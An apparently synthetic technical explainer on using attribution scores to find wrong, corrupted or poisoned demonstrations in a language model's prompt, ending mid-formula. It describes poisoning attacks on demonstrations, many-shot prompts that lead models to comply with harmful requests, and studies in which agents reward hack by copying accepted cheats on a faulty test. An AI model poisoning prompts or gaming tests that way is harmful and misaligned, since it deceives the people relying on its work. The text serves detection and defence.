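# Finding mislabelled, corrupted or harmful examples in a language model's prompt with attribution scores

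## Examples in a prompt, and what it means to attribute an answer to one of them

In-context learning is a language model's ability to learn a task from examples in its prompt, the text it receives as input. The model's parameters, the numbers set by training, do not change. Each worked example is a demonstration, usually an input with its label or answer. The new input at the end, which the model must answer, is the query. For example, a developer can sort film reviews by putting a few labelled ones in the prompt instead of training a classifier.

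Demonstrations serve the same purpose as training data, so their errors matter in a similar way. Some have wrong labels, some contain corrupted text, and some were planted by an attacker. An attribution score estimates the effect of one part of the prompt on the output, or how well that part fits with the rest of the prompt. A developer can rank the demonstrations by this score and check the most suspicious ones first.

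### A prompt with four wrong labels

Take a prompt with twenty short film reviews, each followed by the word "positive" or "negative", and then one more review without a label. Ten of the twenty reviews are favourable and ten are not. The labels at positions 3, 8, 12 and 17 are the wrong way round. Some of the prompt looks like this:

| Position | Review | Label in the prompt | Correct label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
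| 1 | A tense thriller that never lets up. | positive | positive |
| 2 | Two hours I will not get back. | negative | negative |
| 3 | A sweet, sharp and very funny comedy. | negative | positive |
| 8 | The jokes fall flat and the plot makes no sense. | positive | negative |
| 12 | A moving story, beautifully acted. | negative | positive |
| 17 | Dull from the first scene to the last. | positive | negative |
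| Query | A comedy with real warmth and a terrific lead. | (none) | positive |

A person can find these four errors in a minute. Attribution scores become useful when the prompt contains a thousand demonstrations, or when software assembles a new prompt for every query and nobody reads it.

The proportions match an experiment in *DETAIL* (2024), a paper on attribution for demonstrations, which used 100 prompts, each containing 20 demonstrations, 4 of them with a wrong label. *DETAIL* also replaced the label words with meaningless letters, so the model had to work out from the demonstrations which letter stood for which class. When the labels are "positive" and "negative", a model can largely identify the task from its training alone, and it may answer correctly despite the four errors. Results with meaningless letters therefore probably overstate how much a wrong label matters in an ordinary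 prompt.

### Four faults, and how they get in

Label noise means wrong labels that arise by accident, or that experimenters insert by flipping labels at random. Kang, Song and colleagues (2024), in *In-Context Learning with Noisy Labels*, attribute accidental noise to annotators' subjective judgement and to ambiguous cases, citing hate-speech data as an example. Both problems can easily arise in crowd labelling, where many people each label a small share of the data. Language models now write labelled examples too. Xiong, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents*, started one of their systems with 100 records that GPT-4o had generated. To imitate label noise, Kang and colleagues changed the labels of a fixed share of the examples, with every wrong label equally likely. Real mistakes cluster on the ambiguous cases, so random flips are probably easier to spot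 than annotators' errors.

In other demonstrations, the label was correct for the original input, but the text was later corrupted. A web scraper may have saved a cookie notice instead of the review, or cut the review off after "I wanted to love this film, but". Software may also fill a missing field with an arbitrary value, which makes the example an outlier. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026), a review of open problems in that field, makes this point about missing data in general. Correcting the label does not fix corrupted text, since a cookie notice, for example, has no correct sentiment.

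A poisoned demonstration is one that someone has altered or planted to change the model's answers. If the attacker uses a wrong label, the result looks like label noise, except that the attacker chose which examples to mislabel. Clean-label poison is harder to catch because the label is correct and the damage is in the input. The closest measurement concerns training data rather than prompts. In *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, Koh and Liang (2017) tested an image classifier for dogs and fish on 591 images that it had classified correctly. For each test image, they altered one of the 1,800 training images too slightly for the eye to notice and left its label unchanged. This flipped the prediction for 335 of the test images (57%), and altering two training images per test image raised the share to 77%. Only the last layer of the network was trained, so the setting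 is very different from a language model with a prompt. But one observation may carry over. The alterations moved the training images by less than 1% of the typical distance within their class in pixels, but by about the full typical distance in the network's internal features. A check on internal representations might therefore catch poison that a check on text and labels misses.

The last fault cannot occur in the film-review prompt, because it requires demonstrations whose answers are actions or advice. A prompt might contain, for example, twenty requests for help with a burglary, each with a competent and complete reply. The text is intact and every reply fits its request, but the examples demonstrate harmful behaviour. Such examples can come from an attacker or from the unfiltered logs of a system that once behaved badly.

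All four faults can reach a prompt without anyone adding them by hand. Many systems keep a pool of examples and use a retriever, a search program that picks the ones most similar to the query. Similarity is no evidence that an example is correct, so the retriever can pick faulty ones. The choice of retriever also determines which errors reach the prompt and can affect the answer. In the hate-speech task of Kang and colleagues, for example, one retriever returned mostly non-hateful examples, and the model's accuracy was lower but less sensitive to flipped labels.

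Agents, which are language models that carry out tasks over many steps, often draw demonstrations from their own past runs. Xiong and colleagues studied three agents, which queried medical records, planned routes for a car and classified network attacks. Before each new task, the agent retrieved between one and four of its past runs as demonstrations. The more closely the new task resembled the old one, the more closely the new output resembled the old output. This helped when the old run was right, but when it was wrong, the agent tended to repeat the mistake and store the result as another bad demonstration. All three agents were less accurate when they kept every run in memory than when they used a small fixed set, though the gap was only a quarter of a percentage point for the network-attack classifier.

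Deleting the bad entry may not be enough either. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) studies agents that also store general rules inferred from their runs. Deleting a faulty rule leaves behind the later runs it shaped, and the agent can infer the same rule from them again. The evidence for this loop is an association between earlier and later rules, which suggests but does not establish that one causes the other.

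### Three things a developer may want to know

Suppose the model labels the query in the table "negative". The obvious thing to ask is which demonstration moved this answer. The direct way to find out is to delete one demonstration, run the model again and compare. Benihaddadene, Bhan and colleagues (2026), in *TICDA*, write this leave-one-out score for demonstration i as

Δᵢ = L(f(x; D∖i), y) − L(f(x; D), y)

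Here x is the query and y its label, D is the full list of demonstrations and D∖i the list without number i. The model's prediction is f, and L is the loss, a number that grows as the prediction gets further from y. A positive Δᵢ means that the demonstration helped, since the loss goes up without it. Number 3, a good comedy with the label "negative", could well have a negative score for a query about another good comedy and a score near zero for a query about a war film. If nobody knows the true label of the query, the model's own answer can stand in for y, and a positive score then marks the demonstrations that supported the answer, right or wrong. (*TICDA* concerns models that classify rows of a table from labelled rows in their context, but the definition is the same for text.)

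Somebody who maintains the prompt may have no particular answer to explain, but may want to know which demonstration disagrees with the rest. Self-influence measures this as the influence of a demonstration on the loss of its own label. A high value suggests that the other demonstrations do not support that label. Self-influence requires no query or further labelled data, but it measures agreement between demonstrations, not whether their labels are correct. A sarcastic review such as "Just what the world needed, another sequel" fits badly with the others even under the correct label. The measure also depends on most of the examples being good. If twelve of the twenty labels were wrong, the eight correct ones would fit badly with the majority. Self-influence would also not single out any of the twenty burglary examples, because they all agree with each other.

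In practice, developers often most need to know which demonstrations lower accuracy on other queries. To find them, a developer needs a validation set of queries with known labels, similar to those the model will receive. The average query influence of each demonstration over this set estimates whether it helps or hurts accuracy, and the ones that hurt are candidates for removal.

A demonstration can score badly on this measure even when nothing is wrong with it. In an example from ordinary training data, Koh and Liang used records of about 20,000 diabetic patients to predict readmission to hospital. Of the 24 children under ten in the data, 3 had been readmitted. Koh and Liang removed 20 of the others, so that 3 of the remaining 4 children were readmissions, and the model then misjudged many children in the test set. For one such child, the 4 training children were 30 to 40 times as influential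 as the next most influential patient, and the 3 readmitted ones counted as harmful even though every record was accurate. Similarly, *When Successful Memories Mislead Embodied Agents* (2026) concludes from earlier studies that an agent's stored run can be relevant, and can have succeeded at the time, without being useful for the present task.

These measures can lead to different conclusions about the same demonstration. If position 12 held an exact copy of the wrongly labelled review at position 3, deleting either one would leave the other in place, so the answer might hardly change and both leave-one-out scores would then be close to zero. The two copies would also support each other's label and so lower each other's self-influence. *DETAIL* therefore uses self-influence to look for flipped labels and influence on validation queries to decide which demonstrations to keep.

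### The classical influence function

Statisticians have long computed leave-one-out scores by deleting a data point and refitting the model, and the refitting takes the most computation. Influence functions approximate the result without refitting. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s and 1980s, mostly for small linear models, and Koh and Liang adapted them to modern machine learning.

Let z₁, …, zₙ be the training points, each an input with its label, and let L(z, θ) be the loss at point z of a model with parameters θ. Training selects θ̂, the parameters with the lowest average loss over the n points. Now give one training point z a little extra weight ε, by adding ε·L(z, θ) to the average, and refit. The influence of z on a test point t is the rate at which the loss at t changes as ε grows from zero:

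I(z, t) = −∇L(t, θ̂)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ̂) is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each showing how much the loss at z changes when that parameter changes slightly. ∇L(t, θ̂) is the same list for the test point, and the raised T turns it into a row so that the whole product is a single number. H⁻¹ is the inverse of the Hessian H, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how steeply that loss curves upwards around θ̂.

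At the refitted parameters, the slope of the reweighted loss must be zero. Expanding this condition around θ̂, where the slope of the original average is already zero, and keeping only the terms proportional to ε gives a parameter shift of −ε H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ̂). Multiplying this shift by the slope of the loss at t and dividing by ε gives the formula. A training point therefore has a large influence if the model fits it badly, the other points do little to constrain the parameters in the direction of its slope, and the loss at t is sensitive to changes in that direction.

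A positive I(z, t) means that more weight on z raises the loss at t, so z is harmful. Removing z amounts to setting ε = −1/n, which changes the loss at t by roughly −I(z, t)/n. *DETAIL* reverses the sign of the score by dropping the minus, and *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020), which applies the method to text classifiers, in effect does the same. In both papers, a high score marks a helpful example.

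Setting t = z gives self-influence, which Koh and Liang used to find wrong labels. They took 4,147 training emails labelled as spam or not spam, flipped 10% of the labels, and simulated an inspector who checked the emails in order of self-influence. This inspector found the flipped labels sooner than one who checked the highest-loss emails first or one who checked at random.

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and bowl-shaped with a single lowest point, and that training has reached that point. Neural networks don't reliably meet any of these conditions. Koh and Liang tried the formula on an image network that had not finished converging, after adding a small correction to H. The predicted changes in loss had a correlation of 0.86 with the changes they measured by retraining. This result is encouraging, but the network had only 2,616 parameters.

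The formula has a more basic problem with demonstrations in a prompt. It traces a data point's effect through the fitted parameters θ̂, which were fixed before the prompt was written. Giving demonstration 3 more weight doesn't change θ̂, so the formula, applied literally, gives all twenty demonstrations an influence of zero, even though flipping a label can change the answer. The formula also assumes an average loss, which doesn't depend on the order of the data points, but reordering the demonstrations can change the answer.

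### The theory of an internal regression

In one theory, the missing parameters do exist, inside the computation that turns the prompt into an answer. Language models are transformers, networks whose attention layers combine information from different positions in the text. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) shows how to set the weights of one simplified attention layer so that its output equals one step of gradient descent on a linear regression, a small adjustment to a matrix W that reduces the squared error ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖² averaged over the demonstrations. If another kind of layer first transforms the inputs, the regression runs on the transformed inputs. Small transformers trained on regression problems arrived at nearly the same weights. If language models work this way, each demonstration helps to set W, and the influence function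 applies to W. However, the proof covers only attention without the softmax, the normalising step that standard transformers use, and von Oswald and colleagues limit their findings to small transformers and simple regression problems. *Learning without training* (Dherin, Munn and colleagues, 2025) proves more generally that the effect of a context on a transformer block is exactly equivalent to a small change in the block's weights, and *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (Innocenti and Achour, 2025) extends this to more realistic blocks. But Dherin and colleagues could show that the change matches a step of least-squares regression only for the simplified attention with specially chosen weights. In *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023) doubt that the theory applies to real language models.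 Real models train on ordinary text rather than regression problems, the constructed weights would have to be more than 99.99% zeros in places where those of the language model LLaMA are not, and gradient descent on a whole batch, unlike a real model, ignores the order of the examples. They call the equivalence an open hypothesis.

*DETAIL* starts from the theory and computes influence on a ridge surrogate, a small regression fitted to the model's internal representations. Benihaddadene and colleagues also use a surrogate, but they test it by comparing its scores with the full model's leave-one-out scores. This comparison seems the better justification, since a surrogate can rank the demonstrations correctly even if the model contains no regression of its own.

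## What wrong or harmful examples do to a model's answers

Searching a prompt for bad demonstrations is useful only if they change the model's answers. In 2022 researchers disagreed about whether they do, because an influential study had found that random labels did almost no harm. Tests on models from 2026 show clear losses in performance, although their size depends on the model, the task and the kind of error.

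### Wrong labels on current models

In *Rules of Thumb for Decision Models*, Bodner (2026) tested decision models, which receive a text and a set of options and estimate the probability of each option. Most of the work used a model called Jev. For each query, a retriever found the 20 most similar texts in a labelled pool, and the prompt showed at most three of them per label. Bodner then mislabelled part of the pool. Some runs used random wrong labels, and others used plausible ones from the three classes closest to the true class.

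Correctly labelled examples raised Jev's accuracy by 7.7 points compared with a request that had no examples. Random errors in 30% of the pool lowered accuracy by 3.9 points. Plausible errors at the same rate lowered it by 7.0 points, which removed nearly all of the gain. The damage grew faster than the error rate. Plausible errors lowered accuracy by 1.8 points at 10% of the pool and by 19.3 points at 50%, though Bodner tested these two rates on only two of the three datasets.

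Six other decision models lost between 4.4 and 29.0 points at the 30% rate, and 12.6 on average. Four of them ended up well below their accuracy without examples. A general chat model from OpenAI, GPT-6 Luna, lost 11.7 points on the one dataset that Bodner tested it on. The losses were about as large on four private datasets made for the study, so memorisation of public benchmarks can't explain them. Bodner ran the study alone and used AI agents for the analysis. Every task was to choose one label for an English text, so the losses could be quite different for prompts that ask for long answers.

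A wrong label removes correct evidence and adds evidence for a wrong answer. To separate these effects, Bodner took 1,057 queries whose prompts each showed three correctly labelled examples, and either deleted examples or gave them wrong labels. Relabelling lowered performance by 13.1 points more than deleting did. Giving the changed examples the same wrong label lowered it by another 13.2 points compared with giving them different ones. Consistent errors are therefore much worse than scattered ones, which matters because an attacker can make errors consistent.

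A single error often has little effect. On easy queries, which Jev answered correctly about 92% of the time, relabelling one of the three examples lowered accuracy by 2.9 points. Relabelling two lowered it by 11.4 points, and relabelling all three by 38.2.

### Correct examples can also lower accuracy

In the same study, Decider Flash, a model from Perplexity, classified clauses from Scottish leases with 98.9% accuracy when it had no examples. Its accuracy fell to 28.0% with three correctly labelled examples, but was 96.9% when the same examples had wrong labels. The model apparently avoided whichever label the examples supported. Bodner has no explanation for this, but a developer using Decider Flash for that task would do best to remove the correct examples.

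Less extreme cases are common enough to matter. *Confidently Wrong* (2026) describes a test in which GPT-5.4 decided whether contract clauses contained a promise not to sue. With a standard prompt whose examples contained no planted errors, the model answered "yes" to 98.7% of 154 clauses, when about half should have been "yes", and its accuracy was 53.9%. A simpler prompt without examples raised accuracy to 92.9%.

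Reasoning models, which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, can also do worse with good examples. *From Harm to Help* (2025) gave several of them high-quality worked solutions that a retriever had matched to each problem. One solution lowered accuracy by roughly 6–16% on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, and three lowered it by up to 35%. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard science questions, three solutions lowered accuracy by 4–8%. The models included distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1, which are now old, and the experiment did not involve wrong solutions. Still, the results suggest that a fair test of wrong examples should compare them with correct ones, because comparing them with a prompt that has no examples mixes the harm from the errors with the harm from having examples at all.

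### The dispute over whether labels matter

The claim that labels hardly matter goes back to Min, Lyu and colleagues' *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022), which tested six language models, from 774 million to 175 billion parameters, on up to 26 datasets of classification and multiple-choice questions. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, with labels that were either all correct or all drawn at random from the possible ones. Random labels lowered performance by 0 to 5 points, averaging 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice. The models still did better with randomly labelled demonstrations than with none.

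Replacing the input texts with random sentences from an unrelated source did more damage than wrong labels, and most of the setups Min and colleagues tried lost 3 to 16 points. They concluded that demonstrations mainly show the model which labels are possible, what the inputs look like and how to format an answer. This suggests that corrupted text in a prompt can be at least as harmful as a wrong label.

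The effect of wrong labels varied widely between datasets. Yoo and colleagues (2022), in *Ground-Truth Labels Matter*, went back to 17 of the classification datasets and fitted a straight line to each, relating accuracy to the percentage of correct labels. On average, accuracy fell by 0.309 points for each additional percentage point of wrong labels, so four wrong labels out of twenty would lower it by about six points. The rate reached 0.815 points on a hate-speech dataset, where GPT-J's accuracy was as much as 80 points lower with all-wrong labels than with all-correct ones. On a few datasets, accuracy rose slightly as the share of wrong labels increased.

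Many of the datasets with little sensitivity to wrong labels were ones where the model could barely do the task with correct labels. If correct examples don't help the model, replacing them with wrong ones removes no benefit, so these cases provide little evidence about robustness. Sensitivity also depended on the scoring method. Min and colleagues used a "channel" method for many of their results, which compares how probable the input text is under each label. Yoo and colleagues found that this method is less sensitive to wrong labels than asking for the label directly.

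Random labels are also a mild test, because in a task with two classes about half of them are correct by chance. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, made the test harsher by flipping a growing share of the labels until every one was wrong, using prompts with 16 examples per class. With all the labels flipped, a model that followed them perfectly would score 0%, while a model that ignored them would keep its normal accuracy. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% to 22.5%, far below the 50% that guessing would give. The accuracy of small models barely changed, and that of the GPT-3 models fell no lower than guessing would give.

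The effect of flipped labels depended on training as well as model size. The accuracy of Google's PaLM models fell as low as 31% when all the labels were flipped, but Flan-PaLM, the same models after extra training to follow instructions, never did worse than guessing. Wei and colleagues concluded that this training strengthens a model's reliance on the ordinary meaning of label words. *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning* (Kossen and colleagues, 2023) also found that models usually did significantly worse with flipped labels, provided they could already do the task.

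The size threshold from 2023 has not held up well. Krishna Kumar (2025), in *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning*, gave eight flipped examples to Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small instruction-trained model. Its accuracy on film-review sentiment fell from 92.5% with correct labels to 47.4%. A single flipped example lowered accuracy on sentiment tasks by 5 to 10 points. The paper argues that small models cannot override the meaning of a label. Its main evidence is a "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, but this rate counts answers that match both the true label and its flipped version, which is impossible, so it would be zero for any model. The accuracy figures are still useful because they show that flipped examples could confuse this small model without making it fully adopt the flipped labels.

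For a maintainer, partial noise is more realistic than a prompt in which everything is wrong. Kang and colleagues measured it with ten retrieved examples per prompt. These are their accuracies for Mistral-7B, in percent:

| Wrong labels in the pool | Paraphrase detection | Sentiment, five levels | Hate speech |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 72.3 | 47.7 | 74.6 |
| 10% | 72.1 | 46.4 | 71.5 |
| 20% | 70.3 | 44.8 | 67.5 |
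| 30% | 67.9 | 42.7 | 65.9 |
| 40% | 62.3 | 40.3 | 57.5 |
| 50% | 62.3 | 39.2 | 57.5 |

A 10% error rate barely reduced performance in paraphrase detection but reduced it by about three points in hate-speech detection. Yoo and colleagues, who used different models, also found hate-speech detection to be the most sensitive task.

### Prior knowledge against the prompt

Most of these results make sense if a model weighs what it learned in training against what the prompt shows. Bodner turned this idea into a small formula. In outline, each option y gets a score

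s(y) = a·log p₀(y) + b·Σᵢ sim(x, xᵢ)·1[yᵢ = y]

Here p₀(y) is the probability the model gives y without any examples, and sim(x, xᵢ) is the similarity between the query x and example i. The term 1[yᵢ = y] equals 1 if example i has label y and 0 otherwise. The weights a and b set the balance between prior knowledge and the examples. The prediction is the option with the highest score.

Suppose there are two options, a is 1, and every similar example with the wrong label adds 0.5 to the score of the wrong option. If the model gives the correct option a probability of 90% without examples, that option starts with a lead of log(0.9/0.1), or about 2.2, and it takes five wrong examples to overturn the answer. If the model starts at 60%, the lead is about 0.4 and one wrong example is enough. Jev showed this pattern. With plausible errors in 30% of the pool, it lost 15.5 points on queries where its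 top probability without examples was between 0.5 and 0.8, and 5.3 points where that probability was above 0.8.

The formula also helps explain the early dispute. Random labels in a two-class task mostly cancel because they add roughly equal evidence to both options, while flipped labels all add evidence to the wrong one. The value of b may have been low in small or older models, and instruction training seems to raise a when the labels are ordinary words.

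It fits the measured results only roughly. Bodner set its parameters using early experiments and then used them to predict later ones. It predicted 48.2% accuracy for prompts in which all three relevant examples had wrong labels, and Jev reached 54.1%. But it predicted only about half of the extra harm from wrong labels that agree with each other. Several examples for the same wrong option evidently have a larger combined effect than the sum of their separate effects.

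If evidence from the examples adds up while the model's prior knowledge stays fixed, the same share of errors should do more harm in a longer prompt. Yang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found this in *Rethinking the Chain-of-Thought*, using worked examples that contained reasoning steps. They corrupted either the final answers or the reasoning in every example. With four or five examples, neither change made much difference. With 40, either kind of error roughly halved accuracy on school mathematics and on questions about dates. On a coin-flip task with only "yes" and "no" as answers, wrong final answers led the models to reverse their answers systematically, while wrong reasoning had little effect. The largest model tested had 32 billion parameters, and none was a reasoning model.

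The number of examples needed to change a model's answers depends on which existing behaviour they must override. In *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering* (2025), the model needed substantially more examples to follow flipped sentiment labels than to imitate a persona, meaning a consistent character shown in the examples.

Reasoning might help models weigh the information in a prompt. Nguyen, Jiang and Kong (2026), in *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?*, gave language models a numerical task, a description of it and a stated probability that the description was about the right task. They compared the models with an ideal Bayesian predictor, which combines all the information according to the laws of probability. Most models came close to it only with reasoning switched on. When one description in ten was about the wrong task,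 the three models tested with reasoning relied less on a description that the demonstrations contradicted. But the demonstrations in this experiment were reliable, so it doesn't show that reasoning also protects against wrong demonstrations.

### Where in the network wrong examples take effect

Some evidence suggests that a model computes the right answer and then discards it. Halawi and colleagues (2023) traced the effect of false demonstrations to late layers, where certain attention heads copy a misleading label from the prompt. Liu (2026), in *In-Context Fixation*, summarises that work and reports a similar pattern in newer models. Liu gave six models, none with more than 8 billion parameters, eight short descriptions all labelled "cat", followed by a description of a dog. The models gave "dog" a higher probability than "cat" in at most 12% of cases. The largest, Qwen3-8B, scored 86%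 with balanced labels, 42% when seven of the eight labels were "cat" and 0% when all eight were.

Liu then read off the answer that each layer of Llama-3.2-1B would have given if it had been the last. In layers 9 to 11 of 16, the correct answer was ahead in nearly every case. By layer 14 it was ahead in none. Some of this loss has nothing to do with one-sided labels, because with balanced labels the same model also fell from nearly 100% in the middle layers to 49% at the end. An intervention on another small model, Pythia-1B, is better evidence for an override in late layers. Liu replaced the activity of three attention layers with their activity under a balanced prompt, which restored 98% of the lost probability for the correct answer.

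These were all base models, which have had no instruction training. In one instruction-trained Llama model with its usual chat format, the gap between balanced and one-sided labels shrank to 18 points.

### Poisoned examples

Experiments on accidental noise give some idea of what an attacker could achieve. An attacker who controls labels can choose plausible ones, make them agree and attach them to texts close to the expected queries. In a case Bodner reports from a set of banking questions, three retrieved examples with correct labels led Jev to the right answer with 99% probability, and the same texts with wrong labels led it to a wrong answer with 82% probability. Across 800 requests, wrong labels on the retrieved examples turned 277 answers from right to wrong and 9 from wrong to right. Text outside the demonstrations can also mislead a model. In a separate test on 300 support tickets,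 adding one line that claimed the wrong team was correct cut routing accuracy from 87% to 33%.

Attacks that change only the text of the examples are harder to measure well. The best-known is ICLPoison (He and colleagues, 2024), which makes small changes to the examples' wording. Jhuma and Faisal (2025) write in *From Theory to Practice* that it significantly lowers accuracy across many models and tasks, including for GPT-4.

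Jhuma and Faisal tried a simpler version on social media posts about human metapneumovirus, a respiratory virus. Each prompt had five posts labelled positive, negative or neutral. The attack replaced some words with synonyms, changed "is" to "is not", or left the post unchanged. Their main reported result is that 67% of the predictions changed. They also tested a spectral filter that discards outlying examples.

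The 67% of predictions that changed are weak evidence that the attack did any harm, because a count of changes doesn't measure accuracy, which rose from 33.4% to 36.9%. With three possible labels, random guessing would be right about a third of the time, and two independent rounds of guessing would disagree about 67% of the time. According to the paper, a placeholder function simulated the predictions "for demonstration purposes", so the numbers may describe a random stand-in and not the language model, Zephyr-7B-β.

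### Harmful behaviour learned from examples

When a model's answers are actions, a bad example can change how it approaches a task. Vaid (2026) studied this in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, which ran 17 experiments with about 20,000 AI agents. Reward hacking means passing an automated check by exploiting a flaw in it. The agents had to solve programming problems in which one of the tests was faulty, so correct code failed it. An agent could act honestly by submitting correct code anyway or reporting the fault, or it could cheat by writing code specifically to pass the faulty test, which its instructions forbade.

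Agents running gpt-5.6-luna cheated 7% of the time when working alone. In teams, each agent could read a record of its teammates' earlier code, marked as accepted or rejected, and these entries work much like demonstrations. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Vaid also ran experiments that controlled the record, which give a cleaner comparison. When the record contained one accepted cheat, gpt-5.6-luna cheated 96% of the time, compared with 44% when it contained none. The rate for gpt-4.1 was 86% instead of 9%, and gpt-5.6-terra cheated in 58% of cases instead of 17%. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated and reported the faulty test in all 84 cases.

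Agents cheated less often when told that the cheat they saw had been rejected, but many still did. Adding a line stating that an audit had reversed the cheat's acceptance cut the cheating rate from 96% to 68%. Even a rejected cheat shows a working method for passing the test, and when an AI reviewer checked the code and rejected nearly every cheat, 59 of 172 agents still cheated after seeing one.

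Instructions and honest examples also led agents to cheat. With an empty record, 30 of 68 single agents cheated when told in the instructions that code which passes the visible tests is accepted, compared with 4 of 68 without that sentence. When agents could see six honest teammates whose correct code had failed, 14% cheated, compared with none when the record was empty. An attribution score could correctly trace the cheating to those six entries, but a maintainer who then deleted them as bad examples would be removing honest work.

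How far such behaviour spreads beyond the original task is less clear. Vaid gave agents a new problem with an empty record. When the new problem came in the same conversation, 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated on it, compared with 32% of agents that had started with an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. In another experiment, networks of 256 agents saw their neighbours' code without any labels. Cheating spread between neighbours on the first problem, but none of 3,055 agents cheated on the second. The carry-over seems to depend largely on the old example still being in the context, so removing the example may prevent much of it.

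Research on harmful requests has found a similar effect from the number of examples. *What Do Safety-Aligned LLMs Learn From Mixed Compliance Demonstrations?* (2026) cites earlier work in which prompts containing hundreds of harmful questions with compliant answers led safety-trained models to comply with harmful requests. The effect grew predictably with the length of the prompt.

Evidence that narrow bad data causes broad misbehaviour is stronger when the data is used in training. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) starts from the finding that a model trained to write insecure code can also give dangerous medical advice and praise Nazis. Mixing in harmless data can appear to fix this, but the misbehaviour returns when a prompt contains cues from the original training. A demonstration could presumably supply such a cue, in which case its effect would depend as much on the model's training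 as on what the demonstration says.

Context can also change a model's answers to unrelated requests without containing any worked examples. In *The Assistant Axis* (2026), researchers asked Qwen 3 32B to play one of 275 roles and answer a harmless question, then made a harmful request. The model sometimes gave harmful answers when the role had moved its internal activity away from its usual assistant character, and did so more often as a demon than as an angel. It very rarely gave harmful answers when the activity stayed close to the assistant character.

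### Bad examples that leave little trace

An example that the model ignores has little effect on any score based on the model's output. The formula from Bodner's study shows how much the score can vary for the same wrong example. Suppose the example adds 0.5 to the wrong option. If the model gives the correct answer a probability of 90% without the example, adding it lowers this to about 85%, and the leave-one-out score, using the logarithmic loss, is about −0.06. If the model starts at 60%, the score is about −0.23, nearly four times as large. If the model gives the examples no weight, the score is zero, even though the label is just as wrong.

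This result is right for identifying which demonstration influenced an answer, but it's a problem for a maintainer who wants to find every wrong label. A low score can mean that the example is fine, the model was already sure of the answer, or other errors mask this one, as when relabelling one of three examples affected Jev so little. Validation queries on which the model is unsure should therefore reveal more than easy ones. Meaningless label words, as in *DETAIL*, should also make errors easier to detect.

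Scores computed from internal representations may detect errors that don't show in the answers. *From Compression to Expression* (2025) finds that models are notably robust to noisy demonstrations, but that increasing the noise makes their representations of different tasks less distinct at every layer. The measurement covers whole prompts, so it doesn't show which example is faulty.

A wrong label that has no effect on a model's answers can also start to matter after a model update, even if the prompt stays the same. According to Bodner, version 1.14 of Jev lost 3.7 points more to wrong labels than version 1.13 did on the same queries.

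## How a detector of bad examples is scored

In a real prompt nobody knows which labels are wrong, so researchers usually test a detector on errors they have planted. They take correctly labelled demonstrations, flip a known share of the labels, score every demonstration and sort the list from most to least suspicious. Then they count how many flipped labels appear near the top. *DETAIL* followed this procedure, as Koh and Liang had done with spam emails. Benihaddadene and colleagues corrupted 20% of the labels in contexts of up to 4,096 table rows. *DemoShapley* (Xie, Luo and colleagues, 2024) corrupted 10 labels in a pool of 100 examples.

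### Counting what a ranking finds

Suppose a detector ranks the twenty film reviews, and the four with wrong labels are ranked 1, 2, 4 and 9. Precision at k is the share of the top k examples that are bad. Recall at k is the share of all the bad examples that are in the top k.

| Reviews inspected (k) | Wrong labels found | Precision | Recall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 25% |
| 2 | 2 | 100% | 50% |
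| 4 | 3 | 75% | 75% |
| 9 | 4 | 44% | 100% |
| 20 | 4 | 20% | 100% |

*DETAIL* plots the fraction of wrong labels found (the recall column) against the number inspected. Checking four reviews at random would find 20% of the errors on average, compared with 75% here. Precision and recall are equal when the number inspected matches the number of errors. *Benchmarking noisy label detection methods* (Pickler, Kamassury and Silva, 2025) compares detectors at this point and reports the share of errors missed, which would be 25% in this example.

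The average rank of the four bad reviews is 4. A perfect detector would get 2.5, and a random order would get 10.5 on average.

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen bad demonstration ranks as more suspicious than a randomly chosen good one. With 4 bad and 16 good reviews there are 64 bad-good pairs. The bad review at rank 4 has one good review above it, and the one at rank 9 has five. That makes 6 pairs in the wrong order and 58 in the right one, so the AUROC is 58/64, or 0.91. Random ranking gives 0.5 on average. For n demonstrations, of which m are bad with average rank r, the two measures are linked by

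AUROC = 1 − (r − (m + 1)/2) / (n − m)

Average rank can be converted to AUROC, which helps when papers report different measures. In a test on toxic text, Xie and colleagues' method gave ten corrupted labels an average rank of 22.3 out of 100, which corresponds to an AUROC of about 0.81. But only three of them were among the ten most suspicious examples, so someone who checked only those ten examples would have missed seven corrupted labels. Different measures can also favour different methods. In the same test, leave-one-out scores placed three corrupted labels in the top ten and another method placed two, but the other method had the better average rank (25.9 against 29.1). Neither difference means much with only ten corrupted labels.

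Another common summary, AUPRC (the area under the precision-recall curve), gives more weight to the top of the list. One way to compute it is to average the precision at each rank where a bad example appears. For the film reviews this is (1 + 1 + 0.75 + 0.44)/4, or about 0.80. In a long list, the AUPRC of a random order is roughly the share of bad examples, not 0.5, so readers need to know that share to interpret an AUPRC.

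### Why a good ranking is not yet an alarm

Every prompt in the standard experiment contains bad examples. A deployed system also has to decide whether to flag anything, because some review ranks first even when all twenty labels are correct. It needs a single score threshold that works for many prompts, whose scores may not be on the same scale.

Let π be the share of demonstrations that are bad, t the share of bad ones that the detector flags and f the share of good ones that it flags. Then

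precision = πt / (πt + (1 − π)f)

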